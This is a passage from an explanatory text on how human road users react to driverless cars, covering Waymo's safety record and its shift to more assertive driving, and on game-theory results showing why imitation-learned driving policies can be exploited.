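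Lyft, another ride-hailing company, also published recordings from driverless test cars. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* used them and found that people left shorter and more uniform time gaps behind driverless cars. *Beyond behavioural change* used Lyft's data to test explanations other than a change in how people drive. It found that the gaps were shorter partly because people in the recordings followed driverless cars and human drivers under different driving conditions. The driverless cars also drove more consistently than human drivers and differed in other aspects of driving style, which contributed to the shorter gaps too. A driver with unchanged habits can therefore end up closer behind a driverless car, just because a steady car is easier to follow.

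A similar problem affects comparisons between roads with few and many driverless vehicles. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study, distinguishes a change in how people follow from a change in which vehicles they follow. If people always stayed 2 seconds behind a human driver and 1.6 seconds behind a driverless truck, the average gap would fall from 1.96 to 1.8 seconds as the share of driverless trucks rose from 10% to 50%, even though nobody had changed how they follow either kind of vehicle.

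The average can also hide opposite reactions. In another simulator study, *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, more than 90% of participants drove significantly differently among driverless cars, but not all in the same way. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites research that attributes people's reactions to how much they trust the technology rather than to how the car drives.

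### Residents who meet driverless cars

For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people in American cities where driverless cars operate. Of the 34 who said how often they met the cars on foot, 26 met them at least once a week. The table shows how many of the 52 mentioned each kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour around driverless cars | Participants |
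|---|---|
| Being more cautious | 19 |
| Letting the car go first | 17 |
| Keeping more distance | 15 |
| Overtaking the car | 10 |
| Taking advantage of it | 10 |

The cautious participants often doubted that the car had seen them. One stopped and waited when an empty car approached in the dark, and another said they would probably let such a car pass before crossing. Those who took advantage of the cars relied on being seen, and described cutting in front of them or stepping off the kerb at the last moment to make them stop. "It has gotten really fun to play with them," one said. Another had cycled more and more slowly in front of Cruise's driverless cars until they stopped.

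Both reactions fit the crosswalk game, in which pedestrians who think the car might not detect them should wait and those who are sure it will stop can go. Nineteen participants expressed trust in the cars' abilities and nineteen expressed distrust, so the assumption that everyone is certain the car will be cautious is wrong. The game does not account for people who block a car for fun, since they gain no time by it. A company that calculated only how much time others could save by exploiting its cars would overlook these people.

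The numbers don't measure how common these reactions are in the population. The interviewers asked open questions, so a person who didn't mention stepping in front of a car may still have done it, and people may be reluctant to admit to reckless behaviour. Seven participants came from an online forum for people interested in driverless cars, and two more came through their contacts. Even the exact share of people who step in front of cars would not give the number of incidents, because one person who enjoys stopping cars can do it every day.

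### Safety forecasts and experience

In *Machines meet humans on the social road*, Liu (2024) argues that many forecasts overstate the safety of driverless cars because they ignore or oversimplify how people will treat them. These forecasts assume that a driverless car is a better driver without human weaknesses, and simulate what happens when it replaces a person. In the earlier formula, they lower the harm per encounter, h, but keep the frequencies, f, from human traffic. Liu expects some new risks because human and machine drivers don't fit together well. People may exploit driverless cars or become angry at them, and may pick up bad habits from the way the cars drive.

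Some of the evidence for such risks is weak. *How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?*, a review by the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, cites an American analysis of crash records. All the driverless cars' crashes were collisions with other vehicles, compared with 68% of ordinary cars' crashes. The researchers suggested that human drivers might not know what to expect from driverless cars. But the pattern would be the same if driverless cars never hit trees or walls and other drivers treated them like any other car. Crashes per mile are more informative, and Waymo's low crash rate suggests that people's reactions have not cancelled the benefits of its driving.

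Liu's criticism of the method is still sound, but a forecaster who accepted it would have few numbers to use. In recordings of real traffic, people merge about two metres closer in front of driverless cars and, at low speeds, follow them about two metres closer, but both differences could have other causes. At 50 km/h a car covers two metres in 0.14 seconds. The GATEway trial found an effect of 0.2 seconds from a change in the traffic mix, but only in a simulator. The evidence on people deliberately making a driverless car stop consists of interviews and a few incidents on a test site, with no rate per mile.

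It is also unclear whether the responses last, because none of these studies followed the same people for months or years. SWOV reports that pedestrians and cyclists seem more hesitant to cross in front of a driverless vehicle than in front of an ordinary one, because they aren't sure it will stop. Cyclists who had already encountered a driverless shuttle viewed it more favourably but were less inclined to give way to it. This suggests that some of the early caution wears off and people come to rely on the vehicle. People may also tire of stopping cars for fun, but cutting in keeps saving them time.

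People can't learn from personal experience how reliable the car is, though. If a pedestrian steps out 100 times and the car stops every time, that rules out only a failure rate above about 3% (with 95% confidence). The pedestrian in the crosswalk game needs the rate to be below one in a million. People who step out are therefore relying on the car's reputation or overestimating what they have learned from a few encounters.

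A company only partly controls its cars' reputation. Twenty-eight of Nordhoff and colleagues' participants mentioned media reports or stories of fatal accidents, mainly involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires a human driver to pay attention. A crash by one company's car could make people more careful around another's, and a long period without crashes could make them bolder around a new company's cars, which may stop less reliably.

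## Waymo: from deferential to assertive driving

Waymo's driverless taxis drove unusually politely at first, and in 2025 the company made them more assertive. Their behaviour comes only partly from imitation. Waymo uses imitation learning, as Sonmez and colleagues note, and its researchers have combined it with reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The company also designed some behaviour directly, such as keeping to the speed limit and asking remote staff for information in unusual situations. Outsiders can't tell from Waymo's public statements whether new recordings, new scores or new rules made the cars more assertive. The case therefore shows how a cautious policy fares in city traffic, but not how well copying preserves caution.

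### The safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes their crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers, counting every crash regardless of who caused it.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
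| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The bottom row rests on about three Waymo crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58.

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage figures for the areas where its cars operate, excluding freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers should count once for each driver. They also give more weight to the streets where Waymo's cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is two. If Waymo's cars do 80% of theirs downtown, their crash rate should be compared with a human rate of five.

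The last step applies only to the top row. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers raise the human crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, checked the record with a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers had. Their rate of injury crashes was also lower than human drivers', by 81%.

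The two analyses agree less well on San Francisco, where Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes and the figures of Teoh and colleagues imply 76%. Their human benchmarks differ far more, at 6.7 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.3 for Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that gap. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but the result then depends heavily on the weighting.

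Waymo's injury figures are also lower because nearly half of the cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. This can't explain most of the reduction, because crashes in which an airbag deployed fell too, by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, which is a more important gap for judging how other people respond. It has a good reason, since police records treat human drivers the same way. But if a driver swerves around a hesitant Waymo car and hits a cyclist, the crash will not appear in the comparison. Solomon's study of slow drivers also missed crashes of this kind.

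### Crashes from behind

Cars with antilock brakes hit the car ahead less often on wet roads, but other cars seemed to hit them from behind more often. Teoh and colleagues' figures for two-vehicle rear-end crashes can be used to check whether Waymo's cars show a similar pattern.

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the car ahead, per million miles | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Hit by the car behind, per million miles | 0.26 | 0.43 |
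| Hit by the car behind, as a share of all crashes | 20% | 11% |

Waymo's cars are hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars. These crashes still make up about twice the share that they do for human drivers, because other kinds of crash fell even further. The 40% estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and its 95% range runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. Waymo's cars may also drive more on slow streets, where fewer collisions are serious enough to report.

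Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined driverless cars from all companies between 2021 and 2024. In the more serious rear-end crashes, these cars hit the car ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind (95% range 5 to 23). Human drivers hit and are hit equally often. Abrupt braking could lower this ratio by causing other vehicles to hit the driverless cars, but Jang sees no sign of this, because the driverless cars were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. That does not rule out abrupt braking, since a car that is still slowing down when another hits it counts as moving.

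Jang found a clearer sign of caution in sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction. The driverless car was stationary in 65% of these crashes, and a human-driven car in 6%. Driverless cars may stop when they are unsure what another driver will do, and sometimes that driver hits them anyway. Again, these percentages are shares of sideswipes, not crash rates. Waymo's rate of sideswipes in the IIHS study was 77% below the human rate.

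Waymo's own, more recent figures suggest a smaller reduction in crashes from behind. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from the human benchmark. All other injury crashes combined fell by 89%. Waymo does not report how many of the 88 were crashes in which its car was hit from behind. If its cars ran into the vehicle ahead as rarely as they did in the IIHS data, the number is about 76. The comparable benchmark figure is about 85, half of 169. On this rough estimate, Waymo's cars are hit from behind in injury crashes only 10% less often than human drivers.

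Neither source shows the kind of increase that Evans and Gerrish found for antilock brakes. The smaller benefit at the rear also has an ordinary explanation, which is that a driverless car can do much less about a distracted driver coming up behind it than about a car running a red light. It can detect the car running the light and stop before the junction, and Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the benchmark.

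### Why Waymo made its cars less polite

In an NPR interview on KRWG (2025), the journalist Katherine Bindley called Waymo's early cars "deferential". Her example was a four-way stop where two cars arrive together. The more assertive driver usually goes first, so a car that always yields has to wait.

How long a deferential car waits depends on the traffic around it. Suppose it goes only when no other driver is ready to. If there is a 20% chance that another driver is ready each time the junction clears, it lets an average of 0.25 cars go first. The average rises to four cars at 80%, and to 19 at 95%, while a queue forms behind it.

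Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, gave a similar explanation in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". In a passage that Human Progress reprinted, Ludwick says that overly passive cars become disruptive, and that Waymo needed more assertive ones to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy. A resident there had avoided taking Waymo downtown after getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but she now finds that the cars manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver.

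Ordinary drivers taking their normal turns are enough to hold up a car that always gives way, so Ludwick's explanation could be true even if nobody exploited the cars. As the crosswalk game predicts, a more assertive car may also discourage people from stepping out or cutting in, because they can no longer count on it to yield. But Waymo has given no figures on how often people did either before or after the change.

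Competent driving requires some assertiveness. A company that copies only its most hesitant drivers may therefore have to add assertiveness later, when other drivers may have already learned to expect the car to wait.

### What followed the change

Waymo's cars now hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly, according to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025). Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian interviewed by the Wall Street Journal, was in a crosswalk when a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. He guessed that the company had made the cars more aggressive. Waymo's description of the change fits the incident well, but the car's acceleration could also have been a safe manoeuvre that a pedestrian doesn't expect from a car with a reputation for waiting.

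NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) mentions illegal U-turns, and electrive describes cars rolling through stop signs. The connection to assertive driving is less certain in these cases. Waymo says its cars still have to obey traffic law. An illegal U-turn could result from a greater willingness to turn, but also from a missed sign or a map error.

The same uncertainty applies to Waymo's December 2025 software recall, which involved updating the software, not taking cars off the road. Waymo issued the recall because some cars had driven past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. The cars may have done this because they were waiting less in general, or because they misread the buses' signals. To tell these apart, an investigator could run the older, more deferential software on recordings of the same encounters and see whether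 it waited.

Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, called the change bizarre and argued that it weakens the case that the cars are safe. The injury record shows no decline in safety so far. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark at 170 million miles, and the figure was the same at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 271 million. These are running totals, so they would partly hide a recent deterioration. But the last 100 million miles make up more than a third of the total, and if the benchmark rate stayed about the same, the reduction over those miles must have been roughly 81 to 83%.

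Waymo's fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it drove almost all of those miles in 2026, after the change. The comparison still can't isolate the effect of assertiveness, because the first 170 million miles include some of the newer driving and Waymo updates its software regularly. Other software improvements could have offset a small increase in risk. The record also leaves out near misses and frightened pedestrians, which would probably increase first when a car leaves people less room.

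### The freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026. The restriction applies to the company's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

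Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV imposed the ban because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones despite corrective measures, which it considered an imminent hazard to the public. The DMV also cited an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, where a Waymo car tried to pass police patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them. Waymo replied that an incident on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the state to resume service.

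The company also suspended freeway rides outside California to evaluate the cars' performance. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The halt in California was the state's second that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

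The construction incidents are poor evidence against assertive driving, because a timid car that fails to recognise a closure will also drive into it, though more slowly. It is harder to tell whether assertiveness contributed to the traffic-break incident. Waymo had recently made its cars quicker to overtake, and a more deferential car might have stayed behind the police even if it didn't understand what they were doing.

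The ban is consistent with the 82% reduction in injury crashes because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. A good record there provides little information about situations that occur mainly on freeways, such as a lane closed by cones while traffic moves at full speed. A low crash rate on freeways would not have settled the matter for the DMV either, because cars that enter closures could endanger road workers even if none has hit anyone yet.

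### Many copies at once

Waymo's fleet can reduce the risk of each mile and still add crashes if it adds enough miles. If a Waymo mile carries 18% of the risk of a human mile, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than 5.5 miles for every human mile they replace to add crashes. The company argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80%, which is the wrong threshold. But a Waymo trip that replaces a train journey adds some risk from the first mile. A growing fleet's effect on safety therefore depends on what its passengers would have done otherwise and how far the cars drive empty.

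As a fleet grows, cars running copies of the same driving policy also begin to meet one another. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between cars of Waymo's former rival Cruise, in April and May 2023. Two collisions are too few to show whether copies are worse at dealing with each other than with people.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 left many traffic signals dark. In a blog post a few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked at about the same time that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

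Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and said they had worked in smaller outages. Fleet size alone need not cause a backlog, though this history suggests that the checks suited a small fleet and failed in a large one. Suppose that during an outage each moving car asks for help every 20 minutes, and each member of staff can answer two requests a minute. With 50 cars and one member of staff, requests at first arrive faster than that person can answer them. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue levels off with 40 cars moving and 10 waiting. With 1,000 cars and 20 staff, it levels off with 800 moving and 200 waiting, the same proportion.

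The larger fleet still does more harm, because 10 stopped cars are a nuisance but 200 can block junctions that buses and fire engines need. The company may also have fewer staff per car as it grows, which is enough on an ordinary day because requests for help come at different times. In an outage, it is no longer enough, because every car becomes uncertain at once. With 10 staff instead of 20, the fleet of 1,000 would have 600 cars waiting.

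Waymo's account does not separate these causes. Its fleet had grown, but the outage was also larger than earlier ones, and a small fleet with few remote staff might have had a backlog too. The account does show that a check that was reasonable for each car could hold up traffic when many cars needed it at once. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some chances to catch a mistake. If a check would have prevented an error at one dark signal in 1,000, 7,000 crossings without checks would include about seven such errors. Waymo could instead keep the checks and limit how many cars drive into the affected area, but this would leave passengers without a ride.

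Cars that share software can also make the same mistake together, as may have happened when the three cars entered the closure on Route 101. Suppose a driver has a 1% chance of misreading a particular closure. Three people who err independently will all enter it once in a million times, while three cars with the same software and nearly the same view may all enter it about once in a hundred. The average number of cars that enter is the same, but road workers are more likely to face several at once when the cars share software. Identical software also lets Waymo correct every car with one update, although the DMV found that the company's earlier corrections had not stopped the incursions.

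## Why an exact copy can be exploited: results from game theory

A company that puts its cars on the road can measure how well a copied policy does among people as they behave now, but it learns much less about what those people could gain by treating the cars differently. Researchers have proved several theorems about this difference since 2024. A policy can match its demonstrators in every situation they met and still let other actors make a large gain that the demonstrators never allowed.

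### Games played over time

Each player in the crosswalk game decides once, but the theorems concern Markov games, which are played over a series of steps. At each step, the players observe the current state, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars at a junction, and each chooses an action. Their combined actions determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state.

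Some of these games end after a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. Others go on forever, but a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A player who earns one point at every step then has a discounted total of 1/(1−γ), or 100 points if γ is 0.99, so in effect the player looks about 100 steps ahead.

A best response is a policy that earns a player as much as possible, given what everyone else does. If each player's policy is a best response to the others, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. The two stable outcomes of the crosswalk game are Nash equilibria. Most of the theorems assume that the demonstrators were in equilibrium, so nobody could have gained by treating them differently.

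### Value gap and regret gap

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, compare a copy with its demonstrator in two ways. Let J_i(σ) be the total reward agent i can expect under policy σ if everyone behaves as usual, and J_i(σ, φ) the reward if agent i alone switches to some other behaviour φ. If σ is the copy and σ_E the demonstrator, then

value gap = max over i of [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)].

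This is the most that any agent loses from the replacement if nobody changes their behaviour. The regret of a policy is the most that any agent can gain by changing:

R(σ) = max over i and φ of [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ)],

and the regret gap is R(σ) − R(σ_E). Imitation researchers usually measure only the value gap. For an agent that acts alone this is enough, because Tang and colleagues prove that the two gaps are then equal.

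With several agents, they split what a deviating agent gains against the copy into three terms:

J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ) = [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ_E, φ)] + [J_i(σ_E, φ) − J_i(σ_E)] + [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)].

Suppose a commuter saves 10 minutes on a certain route, whether the driver in the next lane is the demonstrator or the copy. If the commuter starts to cut in, the demonstrator closes the gap and the saving falls to 8 minutes, while the copy makes room and the saving rises to 15. The commuter therefore gains 5 minutes by cutting in on the copy, which is 7 − 2 + 0. The 7 is the difference between cutting in on the copy and on the demonstrator, the −2 is the change from cutting in on the demonstrator, and the 0 is the difference between the two drivers in ordinary traffic. A test in ordinary traffic would find nothing wrong because it would measure only the last term. The first term depends on how the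 demonstrator would have responded to a cut-in that the commuter never tried.

The middle term is what the deviating agent could already gain against the demonstrator, and better copying cannot reduce it. A company that selectively imitates cautious drivers may still pick drivers whom others can exploit. If people could already save five minutes by cutting in on the demonstrator, they could save the same five minutes by cutting in on an exact copy, even though the regret gap would be zero.

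A regret gap of zero doesn't guarantee good results for the copy either. Tang and colleagues give a simple game with two equilibria, one of which has higher payoffs. If the demonstrators play the better equilibrium and the copy plays the worse one, the regret gap is zero because no player gains by deviating from either, but the players get lower payoffs with the copy.

### A perfect copy with a large regret gap

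Tang and colleagues prove that the value gap can be zero while the regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the game. Their example has two players who share every reward and can each choose action 1, 2 or 3. In the demonstrated policy, both players choose 1 at the start, which leads to a path where neither earns anything for the rest of the game.

If the first player instead chooses 2 at the start, play reaches a fork. If the first player then chooses 2 again and the second chooses 1, they move onto a path worth one point per step. Under the demonstrated policy, both players choose 3 at the fork. A first player who deviates while the second follows that policy still scores nothing, because the second player's 3 blocks the path.

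The recordings never include the fork, so even an unlimited number of them would not show what the demonstrators would do there. A copy could match every recorded state and action exactly and still choose 1 for both players at the fork. The first player could then choose 2 twice and earn H − 2 points, or 98 in a game of 100 steps. In that game, the value gap is zero and the regret gap is 98.

A successful deterrent is hard to copy for the same reason. If local drivers know that the demonstrators will hold their place at a junction, they won't try to push in. The recordings then don't show anyone pushing in or how the demonstrators would respond, and a copy may learn only that nobody pushes in. Choosing more cautious demonstrators does not add the missing response to the recordings.

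The copy has to guess only because the demonstrators' behaviour at the fork is unknown. A complete model of how actions lead to new states does not always solve this problem, as Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Equilibria from Data*. For any method that learns only from recordings, they construct a game in which the players' rewards are exactly opposed and the copied policies remain exploitable, even with such a model and unlimited recordings. The two players' expected gains from deviating add up to at least 1/(1−γ), which is 100 points if γ is 0.99.

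### From a group of agents to one copy

In Tang and colleagues' work, the learner is a mediator that recommends an action to every agent. Their example is a navigation app that learns from an earlier version how to route a group of drivers, and a driver deviates by ignoring the recommended route. A copied driving policy controls only its own car and doesn't advise other drivers, so the "usual behaviour" in the formulas must here mean whatever other people did around the demonstrator.

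The missing response is still a problem if a human is the first player in the example and the copy is the second, because the human can lead play to the fork, where the copy has no demonstration to follow. Freihaut and colleagues study a set-up closer to this case. They clone each player separately and measure how much the best possible opponent could gain against each clone. In their games, the clone loses whatever the opponent gains.

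Regret measures the most that anyone could gain, but it doesn't predict what people will do. People are more likely to find a best response to a fleet of identical cars than to a car they meet once.

Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, compare a single copy with a whole population of copies. They study games with so many players that no individual affects the overall distribution of the others. A single copy among the original experts does almost as well as they do. Its expected loss is at most

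H² × error × r_max,

where r_max is the largest reward in one step and the error measures how much the copy's action probabilities differ from the experts'. With 20 steps, an error of 0.001 and rewards of at most 1, the loss is no more than 0.4 points.

When everyone uses the copy, small errors shift the population, which puts each copy in slightly different situations where it may make further errors. Lambrecht and Laurière's upper bound on how much one agent can then gain by deviating contains the factor (1 + L_P + L_E)^H. L_P measures how strongly the population affects where agents go next, L_E measures how strongly it affects their choice of action, and H is the number of steps. If L_P and L_E add up to 0.5, the factor is about 3,300 for 20 steps and 11 million for 40. The actual gain may be much smaller, but with a bound this large, a good result for one copy among experts gives little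 assurance about a population of copies.

The limit grows with H² instead of exponentially if the company makes the whole population of copies match the expert population's states and actions. To check that match, the company has to run the copies together, at least in simulation.

### When exact copying is enough

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, examine when a small imitation error guarantees that nobody can gain much by deviating. They assume that the demonstrators were in a Nash equilibrium and that a separate policy copies each of them. If the demonstrations cover every state and the copies match both how often the demonstrators visited each state and what they did there, the copies are in equilibrium too, because each copy then responds as its demonstrator would in every state.

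Both conditions are necessary in general. Without full coverage, even an exact copy can be exploited, as a version of Tang and colleagues' example shows. It is also not enough to match how often each state occurs without matching the actions. Bergerault and colleagues give a three-state game in which two demonstrators always choose the same action and earn an average of 2/3 of a point per step. A pair of copies visits each state exactly as often as the demonstrators but chooses mismatched actions and loses a point per step. One copy could recover the whole difference by switching its action, for a total gain of about 167 points when γ is 0.99.

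Full coverage is unrealistic in traffic, but Bergerault and colleagues have a result that doesn't need it. It applies when each demonstrator's policy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response whatever the others do. The most that any player can then gain by deviating is

2nε / (1−γ)².

Here n is the number of players and ε is the imitation error. In each state, a copy's error is the sum of the absolute differences between its action probabilities and its demonstrator's. ε is the average of this error over the states the demonstrators visited, taken for the worst-copied player. If the demonstrators always choose the same action in a given state, an ε of 0.01 means this player's copy chooses a different action once in 200 decisions on average.

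Dominance solves the problem because a player who wants to exploit the copies can do no better than behave like a demonstrator, and so has no reason to lead the copies into states missing from the recordings.

With two players, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 4 points. This is informative because rewards lie between −1 and 1 per step, so a player could otherwise gain up to 2/(1−γ), or 20 points. With γ = 0.99, the limit rises to 400 points, but the most anyone could gain is 200, so the limit gives no assurance.

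In general, the limit is informative only if ε is below (1−γ)/n. Kieto's simulated car makes 1,200 decisions a minute. If two such cars look about a minute ahead, each copy can differ from its demonstrator at most about once every four minutes for the limit to be informative. A company could perhaps achieve this on an empty road, but dominance is harder to achieve. Wearing a seat belt is dominant because it protects a driver whatever other people do. A pedestrian's best choice depends on whether the car will stop, so neither crossing nor waiting is dominant.

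Bergerault and colleagues extend the result to other games through what they call best-response continuity. Suppose the other players' policies change by at most ε, on average over the demonstrated states. The function δ(ε) is then a limit on how much a player's best response can change, measured in the same way. It ranges from 0, which includes the case of dominant policies, to 2, a complete change of behaviour. The most that any player can gain is

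(2nε + δ(ε)) / (1−γ)².

For the two players with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, a δ of 0.05 raises the limit from 4 to 9 points. A δ of 2 raises it to 204 points, although no player could gain more than 20.

In the crosswalk game, the pedestrian's best response makes this kind of sharp jump when the car's failure rate crosses one in a million, so an error too small for any road test to detect could reverse it. Real pedestrians differ in how hurried they are and how much they trust the car, so a crowd would probably respond more gradually than one perfectly calculating person.

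Rare states can also cause such jumps. In another of Bergerault and colleagues' games, one player delays reaching a state because the second player's actions there lower the first player's payoff. The state is so rare in the demonstrations that a copy of the second player can act completely wrongly there and still have a tiny average error. If the copy's actions make the state rewarding instead, the first player's best response is to go there at once. Similarly, a driving policy that fails only when someone challenges it can have a low average error over all driving.

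Bergerault and colleagues suggest that δ is smaller when players randomise among their actions, because their responses then change more smoothly. Randomising also adds more states to the recordings. But a company may not want its most cautious demonstrators to try risky manoeuvres at random, even if the data would be useful.

A company can't easily turn its imitation error into an estimate of exploitability. Bergerault and colleagues prove that computing even the smallest exploitability compatible with a given error is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, and they expect no efficient general method for doing that. Testing one finished copy is easier because the copy's policy is fixed, so its opponent faces an ordinary learning problem. The company can train an opponent in a simulator and measure how much that opponent gains. If the opponent finds a profitable trick, the copy is exploitable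 in that simulator, but if it finds none, a better opponent still might.

### Wider coverage or more questions

The obvious remedy is to collect demonstrations that cover more states. Tang and colleagues analyse the case in which every state makes up at least a share β of the recordings. Apart from a constant factor, the regret gap of a behavioural clone is then at most

εuH / β,

where ε is the average imitation error and u is the most that a single wrong step can cost, even if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. A car crash would make u large, because no later action can undo it.

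The shares add up to one, so β can't exceed one divided by the number of states. In a game of 100 steps with 10,000 equally common states, an ε of 0.0001 and a u of 5, the limit is 500 points, more than twice what anyone could gain in the whole game. Keeping only cautious demonstrators tends to lower β further.

Tang and colleagues' first algorithm, MALICE, gives more weight to recordings of states that a deviating agent would make common. If a state makes up one recording in 10,000 but a deviation would lead there every time, each recording of it counts 10,000 times. The limit on the regret gap falls to εuH, or 0.05 points with the same numbers. But ε is now the error on the reweighted recordings, which is harder to keep small when so much depends on a few examples. MALICE also needs some recordings of every state.

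The second algorithm, BLADES, does not need such coverage. It simulates how agents might deviate from the current copy, queries the demonstrator for what to do in the resulting states, and trains the copy on the answers. In the two-player example, it would steer play to the fork and learn from the demonstrator that the second player should choose 3.

Freihaut and colleagues point out that both algorithms go through every possible deviation, so the computing time grows exponentially with the number of states. An agent with three actions has 59,049 fixed ways of behaving in a game with 10 states, and more than 10^47 in a game with 100 states.

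Freihaut and colleagues offer two more efficient ways to choose the questions. In MAIL-BRO, the questions cover states that the best responses to the current copy would reach, which requires a separate method for finding best responses. MURMAIL instead trains an opponent to lead the copy to states where the copy differs most from the demonstrator. The table shows what each method requires. In the last two rows, g is the largest gain from deviating that the company will accept.

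| Method | Requirement | Guarantee or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recordings of every state | Regret gap up to about εuH/β |
| MALICE | Recordings of every state | Regret gap up to about εuH; exponential computing time |
| BLADES | A demonstrator who answers questions | Regret gap up to about εuH; exponential computing time |
| MAIL-BRO | Answers, and a way to find best responses | Questions grow with 1/g⁴ |
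| MURMAIL | Answers | Questions grow with 1/g⁸ |

Halving g takes about 16 times as many questions with MAIL-BRO and 256 times as many with MURMAIL. If the recordings cover the states a deviating opponent would reach, behavioural cloning needs only about four times as much data and can be the more efficient choice. Freihaut and colleagues found that in small test games, cloning sometimes beat MURMAIL when coverage was good but failed completely when an important state was missing.

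*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) proves that learning from recordings can fail even when the recordings cover opponents' best responses to the demonstrators. The best response to a slightly inaccurate copy may be different and lead to states that nobody had reason to visit before.

However, coverage doesn't require a recording of every exact state. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, show that a learner can apply what it knows to unseen states if it describes them by suitable features. A car that has learned to respond to a merge at one junction may not need to be trained separately for the next. But the features have to preserve the differences that matter. If the learner describes all states identically, its coverage is technically perfect, but it can't tell a gentle merge from one with a metre to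 spare.

Asking questions also works only if the demonstrators can answer them. A driver may not know how they would react if someone cut in on them ten times in a row, because the way they drive has always discouraged it. The company could show the driver the cut-ins in a simulator, but a simulated near miss is less frightening than a real one.

### Asking when unsure

BLADES and the algorithms of Freihaut and colleagues query the demonstrator during training. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that continues to query the demonstrator while it acts. It starts with a set of models of how the demonstrator might behave and updates their probabilities after each answer. At every step, it considers only the most probable models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability,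 it lets the demonstrator choose the action.

For example, if one model gives the demonstrator a 0.9 probability of braking and a 0.1 probability of driving on, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, the learner brakes with probability 0.6, drives on with probability 0.1, and asks with the remaining 0.3. The learner stops asking once the models agree.

Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves once the recommendations are clearly not in the agent's own style. The learner began with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. Most steps didn't require a recommendation, and the learner asked for help on about 4% of those that did.

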